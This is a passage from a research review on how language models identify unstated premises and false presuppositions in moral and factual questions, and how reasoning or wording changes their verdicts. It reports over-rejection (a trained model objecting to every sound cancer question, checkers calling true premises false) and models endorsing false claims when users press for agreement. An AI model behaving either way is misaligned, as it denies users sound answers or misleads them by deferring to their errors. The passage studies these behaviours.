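| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

This is the best evidence that asking a model for a list brings out considerations it would otherwise omit. The three large models gained 12 to 20 points, and the small ones gained 25 to 33. The task differs somewhat from listing premises because marking criteria describe what a good answer should discuss rather than what the asker believes. The lists are also long. In a related sample, GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per dilemma, far more than most users would read before an answer.

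The scores may also be too high. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored nearly as high as Claude Opus 4.6, which is suspicious. The judge model only had to check whether an expert's underlying point appeared somewhere in the list, and a long list of general remarks will contain many such points. Zhu and Lazar also pooled the larger models' lists for all 500 public dilemmas and compared them with the experts' lists using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. By that measure, only 53.5% of the experts' points had a close match in the models' lists, and only 17.3% of the models' points had one in the experts' lists.

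These figures look very low as recall and precision, but the measure can fail to match two statements of the same point, and many of the unmatched items were sensible things the experts hadn't written down. Even in the 100 dilemmas where the experts seemed to have most to add, Zhu and Lazar counted 2.26 points found only in a model's list for every point found only in the experts'. GPT-5.4 helped to make that count and also had the highest ratio, 4.44 to one, so it may have favoured its own lists.

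About 45% of the models' unique points concerned sensible ways to frame or handle the decision, compared with 21% of the experts'. The experts' unique points were more often about consequences, harms and benefits (36% against 15%). In one dilemma, a journalist must decide whether to write an anniversary piece on a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. GPT-5.4's list included the ongoing investigation and a suggestion to consult an editor. It missed the points that the other band members may be blameless and that another journalist may write the piece anyway.

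If the same pattern holds for the nursing-home question, a model will reliably mention that nobody has asked the mother but may omit that the brother could have taken her in.

### Noticing what matters in ordinary material

The dilemmas in these tests make the moral issues fairly obvious, whereas people who write to a chatbot often bury them. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested what they call moral sensitivity, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. Six models and a group of lay people read short stories, listed the relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons, reached a judgment and said what else they would need to know. Other people then compared the responses in pairs, and the researchers used these comparisons to estimate each model's rank against the lay responses.

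In the first experiment, with 590 assessors and 12 stories from published research, four of the six models were significantly better than lay people at identifying relevant features, and none was worse. GPT-4o did best, with the equivalent of winning about 58% of comparisons. The second experiment had 586 assessors and 12 unpublished stories. The researchers had removed morally loaded language from these stories, which mixed relevant details with irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (equivalent to winning about 41% of comparisons), Gemini 1.5 Flash (45%) and DeepSeek V3 (47%) were significantly worse than lay people, and the other three models did not differ significantly from them.

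The differences are modest, and the experiments can't show what caused the change. The models may have seen the published stories in training, relied on the loaded language, or been distracted by the extra details. The lay responses were also better than average, because the researchers chose the best of several for each story. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people in the second experiment, so the assessors may have been rewarding something other than moral insight. All six models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better.

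Loaded questions may be easier than these stories in one respect, because a word like "abandon" draws attention to the judgment it contains. Suppose instead that the brother writes three paragraphs about his mother's house, his sister's new job and the drive to the home, then asks whether his sister did the right thing. No word in his message signals that he has left out what his mother wanted, so the model's list of premises will probably be less complete.

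There is little other evidence on material of this sort. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 studies of moral competence in language models published from 2020 to 2025. By their assessment, only one study required the model to extract the relevant details from raw information, and only three tested whether models could recognize when they needed more information.

### Several value judgments can complete the same argument

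The unstated value judgment is the hardest item to score because there is often no single right answer. Different principles can connect the facts the brother relies on to his conclusion that his sister did wrong, and they lead to different verdicts when the case changes.

| Possible principle | Wrong if the mother had wanted to go? | Wrong if a nephew had moved her? |
|---|---|---|
| Adult children owe their parents hands-on care | Yes, unless she can release them from the duty | No |
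| Nobody should move a competent adult out of her home against her will | No | Yes |
| Nobody should make a dependent person worse off for convenience | Only if she is worse off there | Yes, if she depended on him and is worse off |

The third principle needs two more premises, that the mother is worse off and that the sister acted for convenience, but the brother may well believe both. The reference list used earlier contains the first principle. If the model had listed the second instead, its precision would have fallen from 75% to 62.5% and its recall from 60% to 50%, even though its reconstruction of the argument would have been just as good.

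Writing reference lists more carefully can't fully solve this. Snoswell and colleagues found that 52 of the 69 studies scored models' verdicts against some reference standard, even though reasonable people disagree on many of the questions. Only ten assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. Chiu and colleagues tried to avoid the difficulty by telling reviewers to remove criteria that assume controversial moral claims. That makes sense for marking an essay, but it makes scores on *MoReBench* weak evidence of whether a model would identify a controversial claim such as "adult children owe their parents hands-on care".

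Zhu and Lazar argued that many of the experts' criteria were too closely tied to one line of argument. GPT-5.4 flagged these and proposed rewrites, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. The rewrites changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. One original criterion was that regularly ignoring a therapist's advice would set a bad precedent. The new version requires only some discussion of the importance of the advice and the user's reasons for hesitating.

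Many good answers would leave out the point about precedent, so the change is fair for a general marking scheme. But it also makes the criterion easier to meet, which explains at least part of the higher score. For a premise list, the change would make the criterion worse, because the aim is to find the particular premise this asker relies on.

### Charitable reconstruction

Philosophers have a standard reply to the problem of multiple principles, called charitable reconstruction. When someone leaves a premise unstated, we should supply the one that makes the argument as strong as possible and that the speaker could plausibly accept. This rules out many premises in the nursing-home case. "Nobody should ever use a nursing home" would complete the argument, but it is too implausible to attribute to the brother without evidence. "If the mother objected and care at home was possible, then the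 sister did wrong" is also a poor choice, because it doesn't explain why those facts would make the sister's decision wrong.

The brother's word "abandon" narrows the choice further. It suggests a duty that comes from being a daughter, because we don't normally accuse people of abandoning someone they had no responsibility for. If he had written "force our mother into a nursing home", the principle about moving people against their will would be the better reading.

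This still leaves at least two candidates. The brother may think that his sister owed their mother hands-on care, or that she owed her mother only regular company and has stopped visiting. "Abandon" fits both, and the second is more charitable because more people would accept it. But if he holds the first, the charitable reading gets him wrong. Charity helps find the best argument for his conclusion, which may not be the one he has in mind. He might also believe that daughters, but not sons, should look after their parents. A model that chose the most defensible premise would change this to "adult children owe their parents care", which hides the assumption he most needs to examine.

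The brother knows best what he assumes, but none of the studies described here asked the people who posed the questions to score the lists. A scorer who can't ask him could accept any principle that completes the argument and that he might plausibly hold. In a conversation, the model can offer the two most likely principles and ask about a case where they lead to different judgments. "Would you still think she was wrong if she visited every day?" would show whether he objects to the nursing home or to his sister's absence, and "Would you expect the same of a son?" would show whether he applies the duty to himself.

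## What happens when the model checks its own list

After a model lists the asker's assumptions, it can judge which are true. Models catch most false assumptions this way, but largely because they are quick to call any assumption false. Wang and colleagues found that methods that caught more false assumptions nearly always rejected more true ones too. For an ordinary mix of questions, a model usually did better by answering directly.

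### Testing on questions with nothing wrong

Many tests of these methods consist mostly of questions that contain a mistake, so a model that objected to every question would score very well. Wang and colleagues therefore tested each method on both flawed questions, which contain a false presupposition, and sound questions, whose presuppositions are all true. They drew both kinds from four collections.

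| Collection | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (QA)² | Search-engine queries | "Where was the Titanic built Southampton" |
| CREPE | A Reddit forum for simple explanations | "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" |
| SynQA² | Database entries with the names swapped | "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" |
| Cancer-Myth | Questions a model wrote from common cancer myths, checked by physicians | Whether anyone breeds guide dogs for children with sight loss from an eye cancer |

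They compared direct answering with PreWoMe, Question to Statement and FP Identification. They also tried Self-Dual-Critique, a system prompt that tells the model to look for errors first and reject the request if it finds any, and GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score best. They ran all of these on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They also ran them on four small open models, except for GEPA, which they tried on only one of the four.

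Gemini 3 Flash also marked the answers from 1 to 5. On a flawed question, an answer gets 1 if it ignores or repeats the false claim and 5 if it clearly corrects it. On a sound question, a response gets 1 if it includes a claim that the question rests on a mistake and 5 if it simply answers the question. Wang and colleagues compared Gemini's marks with those of three graduate students and found Gemini's marks at least as reliable. They left Cancer-Myth out of this comparison because marking it takes medical expertise.

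The problem is clearest with FP Identification, which skips the list. On Cancer-Myth, 92% of Gemini's answers to flawed questions got full marks with this method, up from 29% when it answered directly. But 94% of its answers to sound questions got the lowest mark, up from none. When Gemini could search the web, the method had almost no effect on its scores for either kind of question.

Training a model for the task can be even worse. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B to handle false presuppositions, it corrected most of the flawed cancer questions but also objected to every sound one. The training data may be partly responsible, because all its cancer questions were flawed and its sound questions came from a general science collection. The model could have learned to object to any question about cancer.

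### Why true premises fail the check

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues gave the models correctly extracted presuppositions and asked only whether each was true or false. This rules out mistakes in the list as the cause. Gemini 3 Flash's results follow.

| Collection and setting | False presuppositions judged correctly (%) | True presuppositions judged correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth, no evidence | 93.0 | 32.8 |
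| Cancer-Myth, no evidence, reasoning on | 98.0 | 21.6 |
| Cancer-Myth, web search | 96.0 | 31.0 |
| SynQA², no evidence | 92.3 | 74.0 |
| SynQA², no evidence, reasoning on | 92.3 | 71.7 |
| SynQA², web search | 93.7 | 76.3 |

A checker that called every presupposition false would reject 100% of the false ones and accept 0% of the true ones, and Gemini was not very far from that on the cancer questions. Searching the web barely helped, and reasoning made Gemini reject more true presuppositions. A small model trained on medical text did no better, accepting 31% of the true ones.

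Wang and colleagues conclude that models reject whatever they can't prove. Their prompt probably encouraged this, because it allowed only the answers "true" and "false", with no option for uncertainty.

A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a premise is false. If 13% of the premises a model checks are false, only about 17% of its rejections would be correct at the Cancer-Myth rates without evidence or reasoning, and about 37% at the SynQA² rates with web search. Longer lists also give the model more chances to make a mistake. If it rejects 24% of true premises and its errors are independent, it will accept every premise in a list of five true ones only about a quarter of the time.

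### When checking is worth it

Whether to check depends on how many questions are flawed. Wang and colleagues combine the two marks in one formula:

Expected score = P · V_F + (1 − P) · V_T

P is the share of questions that are flawed, which the paper sets at 0.13. V_F is a method's average mark on flawed questions, and V_T is its average mark on sound ones.

The formula also gives a break-even point. Suppose checking raises the average mark on flawed questions by some gain and lowers the average mark on sound questions by some loss. Checking improves the expected score only if P × gain is greater than (1 − P) × loss, or equivalently, if gain/loss is greater than (1 − P)/P. With P at 0.13, that threshold is 0.87/0.13, so the gain must be more than about 6.7 times the loss. If half of all questions are flawed, the gain only has to exceed the loss.

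The next table applies this to Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth without outside evidence, using averages calculated from the published distribution of marks.

| Method | V_F | V_T | Expected score, P = 0.13 | Expected score, P = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.19 | 5.00 | 4.63 | 3.60 |
| GEPA, tuned on both kinds of question | 3.01 | 4.89 | 4.65 | 3.95 |
| PreWoMe | 4.52 | 3.64 | 3.75 | 4.08 |
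| Question to Statement | 4.37 | 3.47 | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| FP Identification | 4.70 | 1.21 | 1.66 | 2.96 |

Compared with direct answering, PreWoMe scores 2.33 points higher on flawed questions and 1.36 lower on sound ones, so it would do better overall if more than about 37% of questions were flawed. When half are flawed, it ranks first. FP Identification has the highest score on flawed questions but scores below direct answering in both columns.

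GEPA just passes the break-even point here, with a ratio of about 7.5, but its lead of 0.02 is too small to mean much with 100 questions of each kind. Tuning on both kinds of question did not work everywhere either. On SynQA², it made Gemini wrongly object to 28% of sound questions, up from 8%.

Cancer questions may also be an unusually hard case. The Reddit questions are mostly about everyday science, which a large model can check from memory, and on those PreWoMe changed Gemini's average marks by only about 0.1 in either direction.

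The formula treats a lost point as equally bad on flawed and sound questions, which may be wrong for moral questions. If a model accepts a false accusation against the sister, it could help damage a family, whereas a needless challenge mostly annoys the brother. With P at 0.13 and the Cancer-Myth marks, PreWoMe would break even if a point on flawed questions mattered about four times as much as one on sound questions. For someone who thinks accepting a false accusation is ten times worse than making a needless challenge, having the model check is the better choice.

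### How many questions contain a false presupposition

The 13% figure comes from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Wang and colleagues took random messages that ended in a question mark and labelled them until they had 100 usable questions. Two people labelled each question and agreed on 85% of them. Because the sample is so small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 8% to 21%, but even 21% would be too low for PreWoMe to give a net benefit on questions like those in Cancer-Myth.

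That figure is often compared with two higher ones. Yu and colleagues found false presuppositions in 25% of their Reddit questions, which came from a forum where people ask about things they don't understand. Kim and colleagues estimated that, among search queries the accompanying Wikipedia page couldn't answer, about 21% failed because of an unverifiable presupposition. Wang and colleagues cite this as a share of natural questions, but it covers only the unanswered queries. Yu and colleagues put the share with false presuppositions at under 5% in the full collection those queries came from.

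These figures are weak evidence about moral questions. The Reddit figure excludes subjective questions, and the WildChat labellers discarded any question they couldn't classify. The share of flawed questions also depends on who decides to use the prompt. A user who asks for a list because a question seems slanted has already picked one that is likely to be flawed. A developer who puts the same instruction in a system prompt applies it to every question, including the many with nothing wrong in them.

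### What reasoning adds

A reasoning model might check premises without being told to. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested this on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They turned each claim into five requests that expressed increasing confidence in it, from a neutral question to a demand for a supporting article with citations. A judge model then classified each answer as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral. A neutral answer was correct for "mixed" claims, which are neither clearly true nor clearly false.

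The table gives the percentage of correct responses with reasoning off (or at its minimum) and then on.

| Model | False claims | True claims | Mixed claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1 → 58.1 | 64.2 → 75.1 | 25.7 → 7.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7 → 67.2 | 76.8 → 69.8 | 6.7 → 8.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.7 → 66.3 | 80.0 → 77.3 | 5.1 → 7.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3 → 68.3 | 74.3 → 74.1 | 22.1 → 17.5 |
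| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6 → 73.2 | 70.4 → 82.8 | 18.5 → 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 → 73.7 | 87.2 → 86.2 | 4.4 → 3.9 |

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% when the user demanded an article. The two Qwen models show the same trade-off that Wang and colleagues found. Qwen 3 8B gained 12.5 points on false claims and lost 7 on true ones, which by the break-even rule would be a net gain only if more than about 36% of claims were false. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS improved on both, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

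Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 cases in which GPT-OSS or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model's reasoning contained doubts, but the model supported the claim anyway. Usually it had made small factual errors while gathering evidence and then built on them. A model could likewise mark the mother's objection as unconfirmed in its premise list and then write as if she had objected.

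They ran these tests in December 2025, and the leading models have changed since. Wang and colleagues' more recent results suggest that a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, still has trouble, though their measure is different.

### Why models accept premises when they aren't asked to check

Models accept too many false presuppositions when they answer a question but reject too many true ones when they check a list. Gemini 3 Flash did both on the same collection. It got the lowest mark on 69% of the flawed cancer questions when it answered them directly, but it judged 93% of the false presuppositions correctly when asked about those alone. Telling a model to check seems mainly to change its default from accepting premises to rejecting them, and only partly to help it tell true premises from false ones.

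The first default is what linguists call accommodation. When somebody says "I have to take my dog to the vet", listeners who didn't know about the dog assume there is one, because questioning it would interrupt the conversation. They are less willing to do this if the pet is a penguin. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) applies this idea to language models and offers an account of why they fail to challenge harmful beliefs. Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest two further reasons. A model may treat agreement as what the user wants, and training for a single correct answer may push a reasoning model towards a confident conclusion when the evidence is weak.

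Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, tested whether models go along with false presuppositions about German politics. They wrote 1,104 questions that falsely placed a politician at a rival party's conference, for example by asking whether the audience applauded after the Social Democrat Lars Klingbeil spoke to the Christian Democrats. GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition 84% of the time, Llama 3 8B about 16% and Mistral 7B about 2%.

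GPT-4o rejected 94% of the unlikely scenarios, such as a politician singing karaoke at the conference, but only 74% of the likely ones, such as one giving a speech. It also did worse when the two parties were politically close. Because Sieker and colleagues included no questions with true presuppositions, their test can't show how much of GPT-4o's success came from knowledge and how much from a general tendency to reject presuppositions.

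This is discouraging for family questions, where nearly every premise is plausible. Mothers often object to nursing homes, and sisters sometimes stop visiting, so a model that looks for implausible premises won't flag either claim when it is false.

### Which premises of a moral question a model can check

The results on false presuppositions apply directly only to factual claims about the wider world. If the brother had added that most people die within months of entering a nursing home, a model could look for figures and correct him. It would have the strengths and weaknesses found in these tests, including the tendency to reject claims it can't confirm. Even an accurate figure wouldn't establish how his own mother would do there.

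Most of the facts in his question are private, so a model can't look up whether his mother objected, whether anyone could have cared for her at home or how often his sister visits. A checker may reject such facts even when the asker has given a source. In one sound question from Cancer-Myth, a man says that his pregnant wife has breast cancer and that her oncologist has strongly recommended ending the pregnancy, then asks about surrogacy agencies. Wang and colleagues listed the presupposition as a general claim, that doctors recommend termination as part of breast cancer treatment, and noted separately that it came from a doctor. A model that checks only the general claim may reject it, although the man is reporting what his wife's doctor told them.

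The model can accept private facts for the sake of the answer, say how the answer depends on whether they are true, or ask about them. Accepting them is often best. Larson, in *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, complains that models keep asking whether there was a diagnosis when the user wants to know what follows from it. This is an impression he doesn't measure, but the complaint is reasonable. It applies to the brother's report that his sister arranged the move, but not to their mother's wishes, which the brother hasn't mentioned.

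He may also report a belief, such as "I think Mum hated the idea." The model can accept that he believes this without accepting that it is true. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* tested nine models with 18 ways of expressing a belief and found that their ability to acknowledge a mistaken belief depended on the phrasing. The model might therefore treat the same premise differently if he replaced "I think" with another phrase.

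The existing marking scales would penalise a model for asking. Under Wang and colleagues' criteria, a reply that only says a claim needs verification gets 3 out of 5, whether the question is flawed or sound. That makes sense for questions about Anne Frank, which a model should be able to settle. For a question about someone's mother, asking may be the best reply, so a test of moral questions would need a different scale.

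Value judgments can't be looked up either, but a model can say that a premise is disputed, as it should with "adult children owe their parents hands-on care". The results on mixed claims suggest that this may be hard for models. Even with reasoning on, none of the six stayed neutral on more than 17.5% of these claims. Those were factual claims, though, and recognising a familiar moral disagreement may be easier for a model than recalling that the evidence on a health claim is divided.

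A model can also treat too many value judgments as disputed. If the brother had asked whether his sister was wrong to hit their mother, it would be absurd to reply that people differ on whether one may hit one's parents. This is the moral equivalent of rejecting a true presupposition. A prompt that tells the model to challenge every value judgment encourages this error. The moral version is harder to measure because no answer key lists which value judgments are open to reasonable dispute.

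The model can also test a value judgment for consistency with the asker's other views. Suppose the brother admires an uncle who hired a live-in nurse for their grandmother and never looked after her himself. If adult children owe their parents hands-on care, the uncle did wrong too. The brother can change his mind about the uncle, give up the principle, or narrow it, perhaps to a duty to keep parents in their own homes. The test reveals a conflict between his views but doesn't determine which one he should change.

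Finally, the model can make its verdict conditional: "If a daughter who can care for her mother at home owes her that, and your sister could, then she did wrong. If she owed her mother only good care, whether she did wrong depends on the care home." The brother can use this answer without agreeing with the model about what daughters owe. A checker can also test whether the verdict follows from its premises, because that is a question of logic. But even three undecided premises produce eight combinations, so the model still has to choose the one or two premises that would change the verdict.

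## How often reasoning before the verdict changes it

When a model reasons before giving a moral verdict, it usually reaches the verdict it would have given anyway. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) found that the verdict changed 22.8% of the time on Reddit disputes chosen to include many ambiguous ones. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) found changes in 1% to 9% of cases, depending on the model, on mostly textbook dilemmas. Some of these changes were due to chance. Neither study had models list assumptions, so the figures give only a rough idea of how often doing so might change a verdict.

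### Verdict flips and the noise floor

A verdict flip is a different verdict on the same case after the prompt or mode changes. Models also give different verdicts when nothing has changed, because they normally generate text partly at random. A model given the nursing-home question twice may find the sister at fault the first time and blameless the second. The noise floor is how often the verdict differs between such identical runs.

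Suppose a developer puts 200 moral questions to a model with and without an assumption-listing prompt, and 30 verdicts differ, a flip rate of 15%. The developer then runs the plain prompt twice, and 16 verdicts differ between the two runs, a noise floor of 8%. The excess is 7 percentage points, but this estimate is rough even with 200 questions. If we treat the two counts as independent, the true excess could be from about 1 to 13 points.

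This calculation can miss real changes on questions where the model is undecided. If the model finds the sister at fault with probability p under one prompt and q under the other, the chance that the two verdicts differ is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

If p is 0.5 with the plain prompt and q is 0.9 with the list, the formula gives 0.5. But two runs of the plain prompt also differ half the time, so the excess is zero despite a large change in the model's judgment. The developer can avoid this by repeating both prompts and subtracting the average of their noise floors. The excess then equals (p − q)², which is 0.16 here and is zero only when the two prompts give the same probabilities.

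The developer should also run all the prompts being compared at about the same time. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) asked GPT-4o whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem. It answered "yes" in 30% of runs on 5 March 2026 and in 14% nine days later, although the prompt and the model version were the same. He suspects that OpenAI had changed its safety filters. Anyone who had tested one prompt on the first date and another on the second would have mistaken this 16-point drop for an effect of the new prompt.

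### The gap between loaded and neutral wording

For loaded questions, a better test than the flip rate is to ask about each case twice, once in loaded and once in neutral wording, and compare how often the model finds fault. The flip rate counts every change alike, but the list is meant to stop the verdict from depending on a word like "abandon". The neutral version here could be "Was my sister wrong to move our mother into a nursing home?" The figures below are invented and cover 200 such pairs.

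| Prompt | At fault, loaded wording | At fault, neutral wording | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the list | 124 (62%) | 88 (44%) | 18 points |
| With the list | 98 (49%) | 86 (43%) | 6 points |

Listing assumptions first reduces the gap by 12 points. Nearly all of the change is in the loaded questions, as we would want, since the neutral ones had little slant to remove.

A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. If the list had left the loaded figure at 62% and raised the neutral figure to 60%, the gap would shrink to 2 points, but only because the model condemned more people whom nobody had accused of abandonment. Opposite changes in individual cases can also cancel out in the averages, so it helps to count the pairs that receive different verdicts as well. The ideal gap may not be zero, because "abandon" may be the brother's way of saying that his sister stopped visiting, which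 is a reason to judge her more harshly.

Flip rates can also understate the effect of slanted wording because they don't measure which way verdicts move. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added one slanted sentence to a post, such as a remark that the other person always behaves this way, 10.8% of verdicts flipped on average, not much above the noise floor of 8.3%. But the added sentences also pushed verdicts in particular directions. For example, saying that other people blamed the poster raised the share of verdicts against the poster by 4.3 points.

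The available studies either change when the model reasons or change the wording, and a few do both, but none adds an assumption list.

### Explaining before judging

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole?" forum, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models chose among five verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other party is, both are, neither is, or there is too little information. The standard prompt asked for the verdict and then a one-paragraph explanation, and the explanation-first prompt reversed the order. The flip rates below come from 100 unaltered posts.

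| Model | Flips with explanation first (%) | Noise floor (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.0 | 3.9 | 17.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.0 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.0 | 13.4 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30.0 | 9.8 | 20.2 |
| All four | 22.8 | 8.3 | 14.5 |

The two rates aren't strictly comparable. The noise floor comes from the full collection, where 55.6% of verdicts blamed only the other party. The 100 posts were sampled to include 25 for each of the four verdicts that assign or deny blame, based on GPT-4.1's answers. Verdicts that blamed only the other party were the most stable, changing in about 41% of cases across four ways of asking, compared with 80% or more for the other three. The sample therefore has a larger share of unstable cases than the full collection, and its own noise floor is probably higher than 8.3%.

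Another difference has the opposite effect, because the noise floor counts a post if any of three runs disagreed, whereas a flip compares one verdict with just one other. When only two verdicts are possible, three runs disagree 1.5 times as often as two, so a noise floor of 8.3% would correspond to about 5.5% with two runs. The differences for GPT-4.1 and Qwen are probably too large for the choice of posts to explain. Claude's difference is less certain because it is based on 13 flips.

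Verdicts can flip this often without extra reasoning. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva kept the verdict first but moved the instructions into the system prompt, 22.5% of verdicts flipped, including 39% of GPT-4.1's. They describe the instructions as identical, but the printed system prompt also has shorter definitions of the verdicts. A test of assumption-listing should therefore also try a prompt change that adds no list. Otherwise, researchers could mistake flips that almost any change would cause for an effect of the list.

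Explaining before giving a verdict raised the share of verdicts blaming both parties or neither from 15.2% to 20.5%, and lowered the share blaming only one party from 71.0% to 67.2%. The published shares leave out more than a tenth of the verdicts, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. If the nursing-home question followed this pattern, a model that explained first would be a little more likely to blame both the sister and the brother, or neither.

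On life-and-death dilemmas in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), models that reasoned before deciding were more likely to save a group over a single person. Yet their reasons appealed more to duties when written before the decision and more to consequences when written after it, so reasoning first didn't simply make the models think more about how many people they could save.

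Removing the instructions had a much larger effect than changing the order of the verdict and the reasons. The models replied with free-form advice when given only the post, and 55% of verdicts differed from those under the standard prompt. The share blaming only the poster fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of replies contained no verdict. These figures are approximate, because another model sorted the replies into verdicts and agreed with each of two human raters only about half the time. Still, people who write to a chatbot rarely give it a list of verdicts to choose from, and asking for a verdict at all may matter more than asking for the reasons first.

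Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models, whose verdicts flipped 19.4% of the time overall. They examined 9,831 chains of thought from three of the models for signs of verification, such as checking a conclusion against the facts or considering another interpretation. Verification appeared in 45.8% of them and was associated with less stable verdicts. When it appeared under all three prompts, the verdicts agreed across prompts 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never appeared.

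Difficult posts probably lead to both more checking and more disagreement. When one model verified its reasoning on a post, the others did so on the same post 85.2% of the time. The correlation between checking and disagreement therefore doesn't show that checking makes verdicts unstable. It also can't predict the effect of an assumption-listing prompt, which would apply to easy and difficult questions alike.

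### Turning reasoning mode on and off

Madur compared five models' answers with reasoning mode off and on. The 100 scenarios included trolley problems, short cases about loyalty or authority, and current controversies such as predictive policing. For each scenario, the models gave a yes-or-no verdict and chose one of six labels for the ethical framework they had used. The labels included "utilitarian", which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, and "deontological", which judges them by duties. Madur ran each scenario three times per mode and compared the majority answers.

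| Model | Verdict flips (%) | Framework changes (%) | Mean reasoning tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 9 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 11 | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 10 | 532 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 | 19 | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9 | 15 | 2,639 |

Comparing verdicts with reasoning on and off nearly amounts to comparing reasoning first with judging first. The prompt put the verdict before the written reasons, so with reasoning off, the model gave its verdict before any explanation. Gemini is a partial exception because its lowest setting still allowed a little reasoning.

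Three runs are too few to separate small effects from chance. A model's three verdicts in the same mode differed on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. Taking the majority verdict removes some of this noise, so the majorities from two sets of three runs in the same mode would probably differ less often. But Madur didn't run a second set, so the number of flips expected from chance alone isn't known exactly. The 8% and 9% for DeepSeek and Qwen probably include some real changes, while the single flips by Claude and Gemini could easily be chance.

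Madur concludes that reasoning changes a model's stated framework more often than its verdict. That may be true, but the framework, chosen from six labels, also has more room to vary by chance than the verdict, chosen from two. Within a single mode, the framework varied on 4 to 22 scenarios, and the number of changes between modes always fell within that range.

The amount of reasoning also varied widely between models. Claude averaged 33 tokens, a sentence or two, which is too short to state all five premises of the nursing-home question. Its low flip rate is therefore weak evidence of how a full list would affect its verdicts. But Gemini wrote about 16 times as much as Claude and flipped just as rarely, so length isn't the only factor.

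Reasoning seemed to increase agreement among the models on difficult cases. With reasoning off, they disagreed on 21 scenarios, including pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley and torturing a suspect to find a bomb. On average, 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed on each of these scenarios with reasoning off, and 6.7 agreed with it on. The increase would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Madur made. Some of it was also to be expected, because Madur picked these scenarios for their disagreement with reasoning off, and a few would have shown less disagreement on any second attempt. For the same reason, some of the 79 unanimous scenarios were bound to show some disagreement the second time, and four did.

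### Why the two studies differ

Part of the difference comes from the number of possible verdicts. A change from "the other party is at fault" to "nobody is at fault" counts as a flip when there are five possible verdicts, but may not when there are two. Across all three changed prompts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, 52.4% of flips changed whether the model blamed the poster. If the same share held for the explanation-first prompt alone, counting only those flips would lower its flip rate from 22.8% to about 12%, not far above Madur's highest figure.

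The studies also use different cases. Madur's scenarios include many classics that the models have probably seen discussed in training, and all five models agreed on 79 of them before reasoning. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use posts that give long accounts of real quarrels, and they deliberately over-represent posts with unstable verdicts.

The models and methods also differ. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 were not reasoning models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran without extended thinking, so the paragraph of explanation may have been the only reasoning they did. Madur's models had all been trained to reason, and that training may still have some effect when reasoning mode is off. Majority voting would have lowered Madur's rates further.

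Neither study separates these causes. The nursing-home question is more like the Reddit posts than like the trolley problem, so reasoning may change its verdict more often than Madur's figures suggest. But the Reddit posters ask about their own conduct, whereas the brother asks about his sister's. A verdict against her would blame only the other party, and verdicts of that kind were the most stable.

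### Negated questions

Reasoning first would be more useful if it made verdicts depend less on wording. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, tested this with negation. They gave 23 models 14 dilemmas, including one about a repairman who can't afford an operation that may save his daughter from permanent disability and who could rob a store to pay for it. The models agreed or disagreed with four proposals:

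- They should rob the store to pay for the surgery.
- They should not rob the store to pay for the surgery.
- They should save their daughter even if it means they must rob the store.
- They should not save their daughter if it means they must rob the store.

A model that opposes the robbery should disagree with the first and third proposals and agree with the second and fourth. Elkins and Chun ran each proposal 30 times and calculated the share of answers that counted as supporting the robbery. Their index is the highest of the four rates minus the lowest. If a model supported the robbery in 20% of runs for one proposal and 70% for another, with the other two in between, the index would be 0.5.

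Two model families had versions with and without reasoning. The average index fell from 0.48 to 0.23 for Grok 4.1 and from 0.39 to 0.32 for Kimi K2. There were large differences between subjects. The next table gives the index multiplied by 100, with two dilemmas per subject.

| Subject | Grok 4.1, without → with reasoning | Kimi K2, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
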